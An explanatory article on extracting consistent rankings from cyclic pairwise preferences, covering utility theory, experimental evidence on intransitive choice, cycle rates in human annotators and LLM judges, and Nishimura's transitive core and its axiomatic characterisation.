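# Extracting a consistent ranking from intransitive pairwise preferences

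## What makes pairwise preferences inconsistent?

A pairwise preference is a judgement about which of two options someone would rather have. Economists, psychologists and voting theorists collect such judgements and usually hope to assemble them into a ranking. But a person or group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking can match all three preferences. Several fields have developed methods for extracting a consistent ranking from such data, and the methods differ in how they handle the conflicting comparisons.

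Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, give an example with dated sums of money. Someone prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, but also prefers $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. This happens because an extra $50 is enough to make the person wait one more week, while an extra $150 is too little for a wait of two weeks. Ok and Masatlioglu don't find this very odd, and their theory of time preferences, published in its final version as *A Theory of (Relative) Discounting* (2007), allows for it. Still, no ranking of the three sums agrees with all three choices, and neither does any scheme that discounts each date by one fixed weight.

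### The basic terms

*A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, a set of lecture notes by Dean, uses the example of a questionnaire about three snacks: Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kats and Lays. For every pair, the questionnaire asks in both directions, "Do you like x as much as y?" Each yes is recorded as x ≽ y, read "x is at least as good as y", and the whole record is a *preference relation*. Dean's respondent likes Jaffa Cakes as much as Kit Kats, Jaffa Cakes as much as Lays, and Kit Kats as much as Lays, and answers no to the reverse of each question. A yes to x ≽ y and a no to y ≽ x make a strict preference, written x ≻ y. Two yeses mean indifference, written x ∼ y.

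The relation is *complete* if every pair has at least one yes. Dean's respondent has complete preferences, but wouldn't if they had no answer either way about Kit Kats and Lays. A missing answer is different from indifference. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines someone who is offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr and has no feeling about which is better. This person hasn't compared the two places, whereas someone who is indifferent has compared them and found them equally good.

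A relation is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. The snack answers are transitive because Jaffa Cakes come before Kit Kats, Kit Kats before Lays, and Jaffa Cakes before Lays. Many ordinary relations are not transitive. Border illustrates the difference with family relations. "Ancestor of" is transitive, since an ancestor's ancestor is also one's ancestor, but "mother of" is not, since one's mother's mother is not one's mother.

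If the respondent reverses a single answer and takes Lays over Jaffa Cakes, the snacks form a *cycle*, a chain of preferences that returns to its start and contains at least one strict preference. A complete relation has a cycle exactly when it is not transitive. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z, then completeness implies z ≻ x, so x, y and z form a cycle. Conversely, a transitive relation cannot have a cycle, because applying transitivity along the rest of the chain would contradict the strict preference. So any inconsistent complete relation, however many options it covers, has an inconsistency among just three of them.

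A *partial ranking* is a transitive ordering that may leave some pairs uncompared (mathematicians call it a preorder). For example, a partial ranking of three snacks might place Jaffa Cakes above both Kit Kats and Lays without comparing Kit Kats to Lays. A partial ranking is enough for many purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers one of them to all the others. She doesn't need to rank the remaining four.

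### Strict cycles and differences too small to notice

Some cycles consist almost entirely of indifference. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a drinker compares 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the final one. The classic source for this kind of case is Luce (1956), *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Luce's version, quoted in Suzuki (2010), *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, has 401 cups that run from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube.

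Luce explains the inconsistency with a threshold. The drinker has a consistent scale of value, u, but notices a difference only when it exceeds some amount ε, the "just noticeable difference". *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) formalizes this as x ≽ y whenever u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε. If three cups hold 0, 6 and 12 grains, each grain lowers the value by one, and ε is 10, then the drinker cannot tell 0 grains from 6, or 6 from 12, but prefers 0 to 12. These two indifferences and one strict preference form a cycle. It is a mild one, because the strict preferences alone never form a cycle, and it is fairly obvious how the drinker would rank the cups if they could taste smaller differences.

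Every preference in the money example's cycle is strict. The encyclopedia gives another example of a strict cycle, with three boxes of Christmas ornaments that each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball and sees no difference between their other balls. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. The ball qualities below would produce these preferences if the buyer noticed only gaps of at least two points.

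| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In each pair, the boxes differ by two points on exactly one colour, and the buyer chooses by that colour. The buyer does not notice the one-point gaps on the other two colours, which together would cancel the two-point gap. With these numbers, the same weakness as the coffee drinker's, spread over several attributes, produces a strict cycle. A buyer who noticed every gap would rate the boxes equal, but someone who saw only the three choices could not tell whether the boxes are really equal or one of them is really best.

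Groups can produce strict cycles even when each member is consistent. In Dean's notes, three people rank the snacks from best to worst. The first ranks them Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kats, Lays; the second, Kit Kats, Lays, Jaffa Cakes; and the third, Lays, Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kats. Two of the three prefer Jaffa Cakes to Kit Kats, two prefer Kit Kats to Lays, and two prefer Lays to Jaffa Cakes. This is a Condorcet cycle, the standard example of majority voting failing to produce an order.

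### No best option and no utility function

A best option is one that is at least as good as every other option on offer. A strict cycle has no best option, because each member loses to the one before it. If a person is offered all three dated sums at once, then whichever they take, they prefer one of the two they left behind. A trader might even charge them for each swap, which is the idea of the "money pump". Border points out that the problem doesn't show up as long as the options come in pairs. A person who picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z} has a clear favourite every time, and runs into difficulty only when choosing from all three.

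*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) notes that, in general, picking the options that nothing beats works for every finite set exactly when the strict preferences contain no cycle. The coffee drinker can therefore choose without a problem. Among the cups with 0, 6 and 12 grains, the first two are both best, since the drinker prefers no other cup to either of them.

Utility functions have stricter requirements. Each option must get a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For the dated sums, $100 today would need a higher number than $250 in two weeks, which would need a higher number than $200 next week, which would need a higher number than $100 today. This is impossible because no number is higher than itself. The mild cycle can't be represented either. If 0 grains and 6 grains share a number, and 6 and 12 share a number, then 0 and 12 must also share it, which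 contradicts the drinker's preference for the unsweetened cup.

Dean proves that a utility function exists for preferences over a finite set of options if and only if the preferences are complete (every pair is compared) and transitive. The existence proof adds options one at a time and shows that, if the earlier options have suitable numbers, there is always a number that puts the next option in its place. Only the order of the numbers matters, so values of 3, 2 and 1 for the snacks represent the same preferences as 100,000, −1 and −2.

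Developers of AI systems meet the same obstacle when they train on human comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how people pick the better of two answers and developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives every answer a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these scores cannot reproduce a cycle, because single scores always form an order. In the random-preference model of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the probability that majority judgements contain a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

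### What a method can return

Getting guidance from cyclic data requires a rule that turns a preference relation into a consistent one. Nishimura treats such a rule as a function that takes a complete relation that may have cycles and returns a transitive relation that may be incomplete.

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. Nishimura mentions two rules that achieve it but that nobody would want. One leaves every pair of options uncompared, and the other declares the person indifferent between all options. Both outputs are transitive, but both rules discard all the data, even when the person's choices were already consistent. A useful rule must also stay close to the choices, though it cannot keep every comparison in a cycle and still produce an order.

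What it gives up depends on the kind of output. We can compare the kinds of output by adding a fourth sum to the money example, $300 today, which the person prefers to each of the other three.

A *partial ranking* would put $300 today on top and leave the three cycling sums unranked relative to one another. Nishimura's rule, the transitive core, gives this result because it keeps only the comparisons that no third option contradicts. The drawback is that someone who has to choose between $100 today and $200 next week can't use the ranking to decide.

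A *complete ranking* compares every pair of options. It too can start with $300 today, but then it must either tie the other three sums or contradict at least one of the person's choices. Of the six strict orders of those three sums, three contradict one choice and three contradict two. For example, the order $100 today, $250 in two weeks, $200 next week contradicts only the preference for $200 next week over $100 today. The cycle itself gives no reason to favour any of the three orders that contradict one choice, so choosing a strict order requires either further information, such as the size of each majority, or an arbitrary tie-break. The Copeland rule, one of the voting rules that Halpern and colleagues discuss, ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. If a group had the same pattern of preferences, each of the three cycling sums would win one contest, and the rule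 would tie them.

The third kind of output is a *probability distribution over options*, which gives each option a chance of selection instead of a rank. The best-known example is the maximal lottery, a distribution that no option beats by majority in expectation. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), Kreweras introduced it in 1965 and Fishburn first studied it in depth in 1984. If a group of voters had the preferences in the money example, the lottery would give $300 today a probability of 1, as it does for any option that beats every other by majority. Without that option, the remaining three would each get a probability of one third. Compared with a random draw from those three, each option would win a third of the time, lose a third of the time and be matched with itself a third of the time, so none beats the lottery in expectation.

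This evenness has its own drawback, which *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) illustrates with a small election. Two of three voters prefer the first option to the second, so the second has no chance of being selected. Then a third option that loses to the second and beats the first is added. The second option's chance rises from zero to one third, although no voter has changed their mind about the original pair.

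## Do people's choices really form cycles?

The best-known attempt to produce cycles in the laboratory is Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used the five gambles below.

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| B | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| C | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| D | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| E | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

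*Discounting by Intervals* (Scholten and Read, 2006) describes a common pattern in which participants chose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the list, but the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. They therefore preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A. The likely reason, as with the ornament boxes, is that a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning is easy to ignore, so people choose by the prize, but four such differences add up to one that they notice.

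Tversky tested eight students, chosen from 18 because their answers in a first session tended towards this pattern, and showed them each pair 20 times. The experiment could therefore show that some people have cyclic preferences, but not how common such people are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober doubted that it showed even that some people have them. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), they re-examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and argued that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from one occasion to the next.

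### Telling a cycle from noise

A cycle in a set of answers can have three sources. One person with a consistent ranking may make random errors. One person may have stable cyclic preferences and repeat the same answers. Or several people may each have a consistent ranking, but their majority preferences form a cycle.

Random error alone can produce many cycles. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C but gives the wrong answer in a fifth of comparisons. Their three answers form a cycle if only the answer about A and C is wrong (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%) or if only that answer is right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%), for a total of 16%. Five gambles contain ten sets of three, so this person would average 1.6 cyclic triples in a single pass through Tversky's pairs. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would form a cycle in 25% of triples.

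Repeating the questions helps distinguish errors from a stable cycle. Over 20 rounds, the person who errs a fifth of the time will choose A over C about 16 times, so their most frequent answers reveal the ranking. A person with a stable cycle will choose C over A in most rounds.

Judging whether the frequencies are compatible with a consistent ranking also requires a model of how people err. *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* (Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues, 2018) describes the main kinds. In a *tremble* model, a person has one true preference for each pair and sometimes answers against it, at a rate that may differ from pair to pair. In a *Fechnerian* model, a person errs less often when the preference is stronger. An example is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that x beats y equal the difference between their scores. In a *random preference* model,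 the person makes no errors, but their ranking changes from one occasion to another.

Researchers usually test choice frequencies against one of two conditions. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Frequencies of 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 40% for A over C violate it, because the most frequent choices form a cycle.

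A stricter condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, requires the frequency of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the higher of the other two frequencies. If the person in the example chose A over C 55% of the time, they would satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one, which requires at least 70%. A tremble model with error rates below one half always satisfies the weak condition. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both.

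Choices that violate only the strong condition may contain a circular component too small to change the ranking. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows this with average preference margins instead of frequencies. In its example, a ranking contributes margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. A circular component adds 1 to each of the first two margins and subtracts 1 from the third, giving 2, 2 and 1. A still beats C, but by less than it beats B. If the circular component were three times as large, the margins would be 4, 4 and −1, and C would beat A.

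A random preference model can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose a person switches between the three rankings from the snack example (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), using each a third of the time. Two-thirds of the time, this person will choose A over B, and the same is true for B over C and C over A. These more frequent choices form a cycle, although every choice follows a consistent ranking. This is why Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober did not accept violations of weak stochastic transitivity as proof of cyclic preferences.

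Their explanation cannot cover every pattern of choices. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of rankings the three frequencies add up to at most 2. Frequencies of two-thirds each add up to exactly 2, but frequencies of 80% each would add up to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Below that limit, choice frequencies alone often can't show whether a person's preferences are transitive. A person with a stable cycle who errs a third of the time would also choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. So a study whose data fit a mixture of rankings shows only that transitive preferences are possible. The dispute continues. Singh and Davidov regard intransitivity as a recurring finding and cite reports of it from 2008, 2014 and 2021, but they also cite work from 1985 and 1992 that questions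 how common it is.

### Sooner and later rewards

The most famous anomaly in choices over time can be represented by giving each date a single weight, so it is not a cycle. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which Scholten and Read recount, most people preferred 100 Dutch guilders now to 110 in four weeks, but preferred 110 guilders in 30 weeks to 100 in 26 weeks. People who choose this way discount a four-week wait more heavily when it starts now. Cycles are harder to accommodate, and Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, suggest they are the more intriguing anomaly because economists treat transitivity as a basic part of rationality.

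Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, looked for cycles directly. Their options included 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. The most common pattern was to choose the sooner reward in each neighbouring pair, but 10 guilders in seven weeks over 7 in one week.

Read proposed an explanation in 2001, after experiments on how the length of a wait affects discounting. To measure the effect, one can ask people what amount in three years is as good as £100 in one year. One can then ask in two steps, first for the equivalent amount in two years and then for the amount in three years that is as good as that. If people discounted each date by one fixed weight, both methods would give the same answer. According to Scholten and Read, all the evidence available by 2006 showed that people discount more in total when the interval is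 split into parts, which Read called *subadditive discounting*.

Read's formula multiplies the later reward by exp(−k·Lᵃ), where L is the time between the two rewards, k is positive and a lies between 0 and 1. Like a relative discount function, it depends on both dates. With L in weeks, k = 0.14 and a = 0.5 (values chosen for illustration), the formula reproduces the guilder cycle.

| Choice | Time between rewards | Discounted value of the later reward | Preferred |
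|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 guilders | 1 week | 6.95 | 7 guilders |
| 8 or 9 guilders | 2 weeks | 7.38 | 8 guilders |
| 9 or 10 guilders | 3 weeks | 7.85 | 9 guilders |
| 7 or 10 guilders | 6 weeks | 7.10 | 10 guilders |

The penalty for the six-week wait is much smaller than the combined penalty for the three shorter waits, because the square root of 6 is about 2.4, while the square roots of 1, 2 and 3 add up to about 4.1.

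Cycles can also run the other way. In two experiments, Scholten and Read used waits that were short relative to the differences in money, and found that people discounted a whole interval more than its parts. Someone who chooses like this accepts each short wait but refuses the long one, as in Ok and Masatlioglu's money example.

The guilder result, however, describes only the most common choice in each pair, so it could be a Condorcet cycle among people who are each consistent. Three voters with the rankings below would be enough to produce one.

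| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 7 guilders | 8 guilders | 9 guilders | 10 guilders |
| Voter 2 | 8 guilders | 9 guilders | 10 guilders | 7 guilders |
| Voter 3 | 9 guilders | 10 guilders | 7 guilders | 8 guilders |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer 7 guilders to 8, voters 1 and 2 prefer 8 to 9, and all three prefer 9 to 10. But voters 2 and 3 prefer 10 guilders to 7. The majority preferences form the same cycle that Roelofsma and Read observed.

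Later researchers therefore tried to separate differences between people from cycles within one person. Tsai and Böckenholt (2008), in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, objected to the usual assumption that all inconsistency is independent random error. Their statistical model includes that assumption as a special case, but also lets an option's value depend systematically on the option it is compared with.

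Scholten and Read, in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (2010), put pairs of questions to the same 196 people. Offered $100 in 19 months or $118 in 22 months, 60% took the earlier sum. Offered $100 in 16 months or $136 in 22 months, which doubles both the extra wait and the extra money, 62% took the later sum. About a third of participants switched between the two questions, 82% of them from the earlier sum to the later one (roughly 55 people against 12). Random error alone would not explain this imbalance if the two questions had the same true answer.

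These switches are not cycles, because a cycle would also require answers about the pairs in between. Scholten and Read infer that the switches conflict with transitivity by making two standard assumptions, that people discount a given wait no more when it lies further in the future and that each extra dollar matters no more than the last. A reader who doubts either assumption can still accept transitivity.

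The most thorough test of individuals' choices found little evidence of cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues analysed the repeated choices of 61 people over six sets of rewards payable at different dates, fitting 20 models to each person separately. All 20 models assume transitive preferences but differ in how they allow choices to vary. They found no systematic violations of transitivity, though different models fit different people and different sets of rewards. Regenwetter and colleagues also warn that almost nobody may behave like the "prototypical" decision maker whom researchers construct from group averages. Their result is limited to the rewards they used, and they left models that permit cycles to a separate study with different rewards and participants.

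Cycles can be rare even if people don't value each reward separately. *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference* (2017), a commentary on a test by Dai, accepts that intransitive choices between rewards paid at different times are rare. It argues that this does not count against theories in which people compare the two sums of money with each other and the two waits with each other. Such theories allow cycles for some combinations of rewards but don't predict them for all.

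### Human annotators

Few published studies report how often people's preferences form cycles when they compare AI outputs. To measure this, researchers need the same person to compare every pair from a set of at least three answers to the same question. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human judgements of long answers, but it reports cycle rates only for language models.

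*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures how noisy individual annotators are. Ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which fits the Fechnerian idea that people err less when their preference is strong.

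We can use these figures to roughly estimate how many cycles error alone would produce. If annotators err independently and equally often on every pair, an error rate of 20% would give the observed agreement, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. As calculated earlier, someone with a consistent ranking and that error rate forms a cycle in 16% of triples. The sample is tiny and the assumption is crude, but this estimate suggests that a cycle rate in the teens would not be evidence of cyclic preferences.

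Annotators may also have no settled preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators in an experiment failed to notice that their stated preferences had been swapped. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking judgements before developers use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with checks such as whether an annotator gives the same answer over time and under different wordings. Developers would exclude judgements that fail every check, or rewrite the questions, and give weight to judgements that pass only some. The paper does not estimate how much of the inconsistent data is cyclic.

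Disagreement between annotators is another source of cycles. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) cites agreement between annotators as low as 65.7%, so pooled judgements could contain majority cycles.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a human annotator to pick the better of two answers. Cycle rates for these judges are easier to find. Jahan's and Yu's groups have measured them, as have Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* and Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) in *Close and Sort*, but the four groups count different things.

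| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions on which three models' answers cycle | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Testable triples of answers that cycle | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | The same | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | The same | 15.3% |
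| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers that belong to a cyclic group | 68.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten judges | Sets of seven systems with a majority cycle over five questions | 34.7% |

The GPT-3.5-Turbo rates are close to the 25% that coin tosses would give, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this judge couldn't tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, and its rate was highest when the three models it compared were about equally good. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Xu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and conclude that position bias contributes to the cycles but isn't the only cause.

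Jahan and colleagues exclude triples as untestable when the first two choices already rule out a cycle, for instance because the same answer won both. Random choices would form a cycle in half of the remaining triples, so the cycle rates they report look higher than they would on Xu and colleagues' measure.

The 68% that Yu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Max is the share of answers from which a chain of preferences leads through other answers and back again, leaving out groups in which every pair is tied. The share of triples that are cyclic can be much lower. If a judge ranks ten answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first, all ten answers count, but only 8 of the 120 triples are cyclic.

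In Liu and colleagues' data, the cycles come entirely from pooling questions. A judge gives each answer to a question a single quality score, so its preferences on any one question always form an order. But when they combined five questions and counted which system won more often, 1,249 of 3,600 sets contained a majority cycle. The questions take the place of the three voters. Pooling more questions may reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues found no such cycles among 20 models after averaging over a whole benchmark, although their models also differed more in ability. The single judges named in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

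None of these rates separates random error from stable cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to separate them in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by repeating questions, though the questions were not about AI outputs. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life, with 50 items in each task. Each model compared every pair several times, in both orders and in four wordings.

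Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the results with simulated choices from a single noisy ordering. In nearly every case, the models' violations were larger than noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. The test rules out fixed scores with independent noise, but not a tremble model in which some pairs have much higher error rates than others.

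Chawla and colleagues explain the pattern as a mixture of several consistent orderings, which often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. The orderings seem to reflect different values in some tasks and persistent mistakes in others. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. For people's answers to the moral dilemmas, the same method found three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first favored saving children and pregnant women, while the second favored saving doctors and executives over them.

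## Which comparisons does the transitive core keep, and why those?

In the money example, the person prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, but they also prefer the $250 to $200 next week, and the $200 to the $100. The transitive core keeps a preference for x over y only if there is no third option z such that the person prefers y to z and z to x, so it drops the preference for $100 over $250.

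Nishimura defines the rule by two conditions. The core places x at least as high as y if, for every option z:

- z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and
- y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

Under the first condition, anything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y. Under the second, x must be at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as. The first condition also guarantees that the person's own answer was x ≽ y, because x is at least as good as itself and so must be at least as good as y.

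If the first condition fails for some z, then z ≽ x but not z ≽ y. The data cover every pair, so the person must prefer y to z, which gives y ≻ z ≽ x. If the second condition fails, the same reasoning gives y ≽ z ≻ x. Nishimura says such a z "conflicts" with the preference for x over y. At least one of the two steps from y back to x must be strict, so if the person is indifferent between y and z and between z and x, z is not evidence against x ≽ y.

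The result is always transitive. Suppose the core places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as w. Any option at least as good as x is then at least as good as y, and therefore at least as good as w. Likewise, if w is at least as good as some option, then y is too, and therefore x is too. Both conditions hold for x and w, so the core places x at least as high as w.

### Computing the core

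Computing the core of n options means checking each comparison x ≽ y against the other n − 2 options and dropping the comparison if any of them conflicts with it. This takes at most n(n − 1)(n − 2) checks, or 970,200 for 100 options, which a computer can do easily. Collecting the data is harder, since someone has to compare 4,950 pairs.

The core keeps none of the preferences among the three cycling sums of money, because each preference between two sums conflicts with how those two compare with the third. If we add $300 today, the core ranks it above the other three. A conflict with "$300 today over $100 today", for example, would need a third sum at least as good as $300 today, and there isn't one.

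A longer example from Nishimura shows how much damage a single odd preference can do. Someone compares the numbers from 1 to 10 and always prefers the larger, except that they prefer 1 over 10. The judge in the previous section had the same pattern, ranking ten answers consistently but preferring the last to the first.

| Comparison | Number of pairs | Conflicting options | Does the core keep it? |
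|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 10 | 1 | 2 to 9 | No |
| 10 over each of 2 to 9 | 8 | 1 | No |
| Each of 2 to 9 over 1 | 8 | 10 | No |
| Larger over smaller among 2 to 9 | 28 | None | Yes |

The core keeps 28 of the 45 comparisons. It ranks the numbers from 9 down to 2 and doesn't compare 1 or 10 with anything. The one reversed pair, 1 over 10, leads to the removal of 17 comparisons because the core drops any comparison that conflicts with even one option. This seems harsh on the 16 comparisons other than 1 over 10, since only one option conflicts with each of them. Eight options conflict with 1 over 10, so most people would blame that preference for the inconsistency.

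If the reversed options are d places apart in the ranking, and d is at least 2, the core loses 2d − 1 comparisons. Reversing 4 and 6 would remove only three. Reversing two neighbours removes none, because the result is another consistent ranking. In a longer list, even the largest loss from one reversal is a small share of the total. With 100 numbers and a preference for 1 over 100, the core loses 197 of 4,950 comparisons, or about 4%.

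### Six axioms

Besides proposing this rule, Nishimura listed six properties, or axioms, that a rule for turning complete preferences into a partial ranking should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | The rule places x at least as high as y only if x ≽ y. | It should not credit people with preferences they never expressed. |
| Principle of revealed preferences | If x ≽ y and this preference belongs to no cycle, the rule keeps it. | Without any sign of a mistake, a choice is good evidence of what someone prefers. |
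| Neutrality | If we rename the options, the output changes only in its names. | Only the pattern of choices should matter. |
| Inverse | If we reverse every preference, the output is reversed. | A record of which option is worse holds the same information as a record of which is better. |
| Downward consistency | If the rule keeps x over y with data on many options, it also keeps x over y with data on only some of them. | Removing options can remove cycles but cannot create any. |
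| Upward consistency | If the rule keeps x over y in every set of three options that includes both, it keeps x over y in the full data. | In complete data, every longer cycle has a cycle of three within it. |

Prudence and the principle of revealed preferences together imply that the rule leaves consistent preferences unchanged. Prudence still allows the rule to turn an indifference into a strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between x and y has said both x ≽ y and y ≽ x, and the rule may keep one and drop the other.

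Nishimura's theorem is that, when there are at least four options, the transitive core is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms.

### Why triples are enough

The proof starts from the two consistency axioms. By downward consistency, any comparison that a rule keeps in the full data must also be kept in every triple that contains it. By upward consistency, any comparison kept in all of those triples must be kept in the full data. Two rules that satisfy the axioms and agree on every triple must therefore agree on the full data, so the rest of the proof works out what the axioms require for each kind of triple.

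Consistent triples stay as they are. Apart from the names of the options, there are only three kinds of inconsistent triple.

Suppose a person strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same cycle, so neutrality requires the rule to keep all three preferences or none. If it kept A over B and B over C, transitivity would force it to place A over C, which prudence forbids because the person prefers C to A. The rule must therefore keep none of the three.

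The coffee drinker's only strict preference is for 0 grains of sugar over 12. They are indifferent between 0 and 6 and between 6 and 12. The cycle runs from 0 to 12 to 6 and back to 0. The judgements that 0 is at least as good as 6 and 6 at least as good as 12 are not part of this cycle, so the principle of revealed preferences keeps both. That leaves the judgements that 12 is at least as good as 6 and 6 at least as good as 0. Reversing every preference and then swapping the names of 0 and 12 gives the original triple, so the inverse and neutrality axioms require the rule to keep both of these judgements or neither. Keeping both would place 12 at least as high as 0, which prudence forbids. The rule must therefore drop both, which ranks 0 above 6 and 6 above 12.

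Suppose a triple has two strict preferences, A ≻ B and B ≻ C, and the person is indifferent between A and C. The judgement that A is at least as good as C belongs to no cycle, so the rule keeps it. The rule cannot also keep the judgement that C is at least as good as A, which would make them equal. If it did, we could add an option D that loses to A and C but beats B. Every other triple that contains A and C, or A and D, is consistent, so upward consistency would place C at least as high as A, and A at least as high as D. Transitivity would then place C at least as high as D. By downward consistency, this would have to hold with only B, C and D in the data. But B ≻ C, C ≻ D and D ≻ B form a strict cycle, where the rule keeps nothing.

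A longer argument of the same kind shows that the rule cannot keep A over B and B over C either. It keeps only A over C. This is odd, because the rule drops both of the person's strict preferences and turns their indifference between A and C into a strict preference. The argument also depends on adding a fourth option. Nishimura notes in a 2014 draft of the paper that the theorem is false when only three options exist.

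This shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the core does satisfy them. For example, it is neutral because its definition doesn't depend on the options' names. It is downward consistent because a third option that conflicts with a comparison in a small set also conflicts with it in any larger set.

### Which axioms could a critic reject?

For each of the six axioms, Nishimura describes a rule other than the transitive core that satisfies the remaining five. So no axiom is redundant, and someone who rejects one has no reason to accept the core as the only choice.

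The core loses the 17 comparisons because of the downward consistency axiom. With all ten numbers in view, we seem to have good reason to keep 10 over 5 and treat the preference for 1 over 10 as the mistake. But if we look only at 1, 5 and 10, the three preferences form a strict cycle and nothing distinguishes them, so the rule has to drop them all. Downward consistency then prevents it from keeping 10 over 5 in the full data. A critic can reply that more data may show which preference was the mistake, so a comparison that looks doubtful among three options can look sound among ten. Nishimura's example of a rule without this axiom is artificial. It copies the core except for one pattern of four options, where it treats two pairs as indifferent. But giving up the axiom would also allow rules that count conflicts.

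Anyone who needs a complete ranking must give up prudence, because a complete ranking of a strict cycle always includes a comparison the person denied. The point system, which ranks options by how many others they are at least as good as, violates prudence for this reason. Nishimura's example of a rule that violates only prudence declares all options equally good, which makes it useless.

Dropping the principle of revealed preferences would allow a rule that leaves every pair uncompared, which few people would want. But the principle has a weakness, because people can make the same mistake consistently. The core can correct mistakes only where they produce inconsistent choices, so it can rank one option strictly above another that the person values more. Nishimura points out that economists don't adopt the principle when they study choices shaped by habit or temptation. The 2014 draft also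 mentions people with limited attention, who overlook some of their options.

Neutrality rules out special treatment of particular options. Without it, a rule could single out two options and keep the person's preference between them even when that preference belongs to a strict cycle. This might be sensible if we knew the person had thought harder about that pair. The draft defends the core as a "model-free" method, and accepts that a more specific theory of how someone chooses often allows finer conclusions. For example, someone who knew how the buyer of Christmas ornaments overlooks small gaps could conclude that the three boxes are equally good, whereas the core leaves them uncompared.

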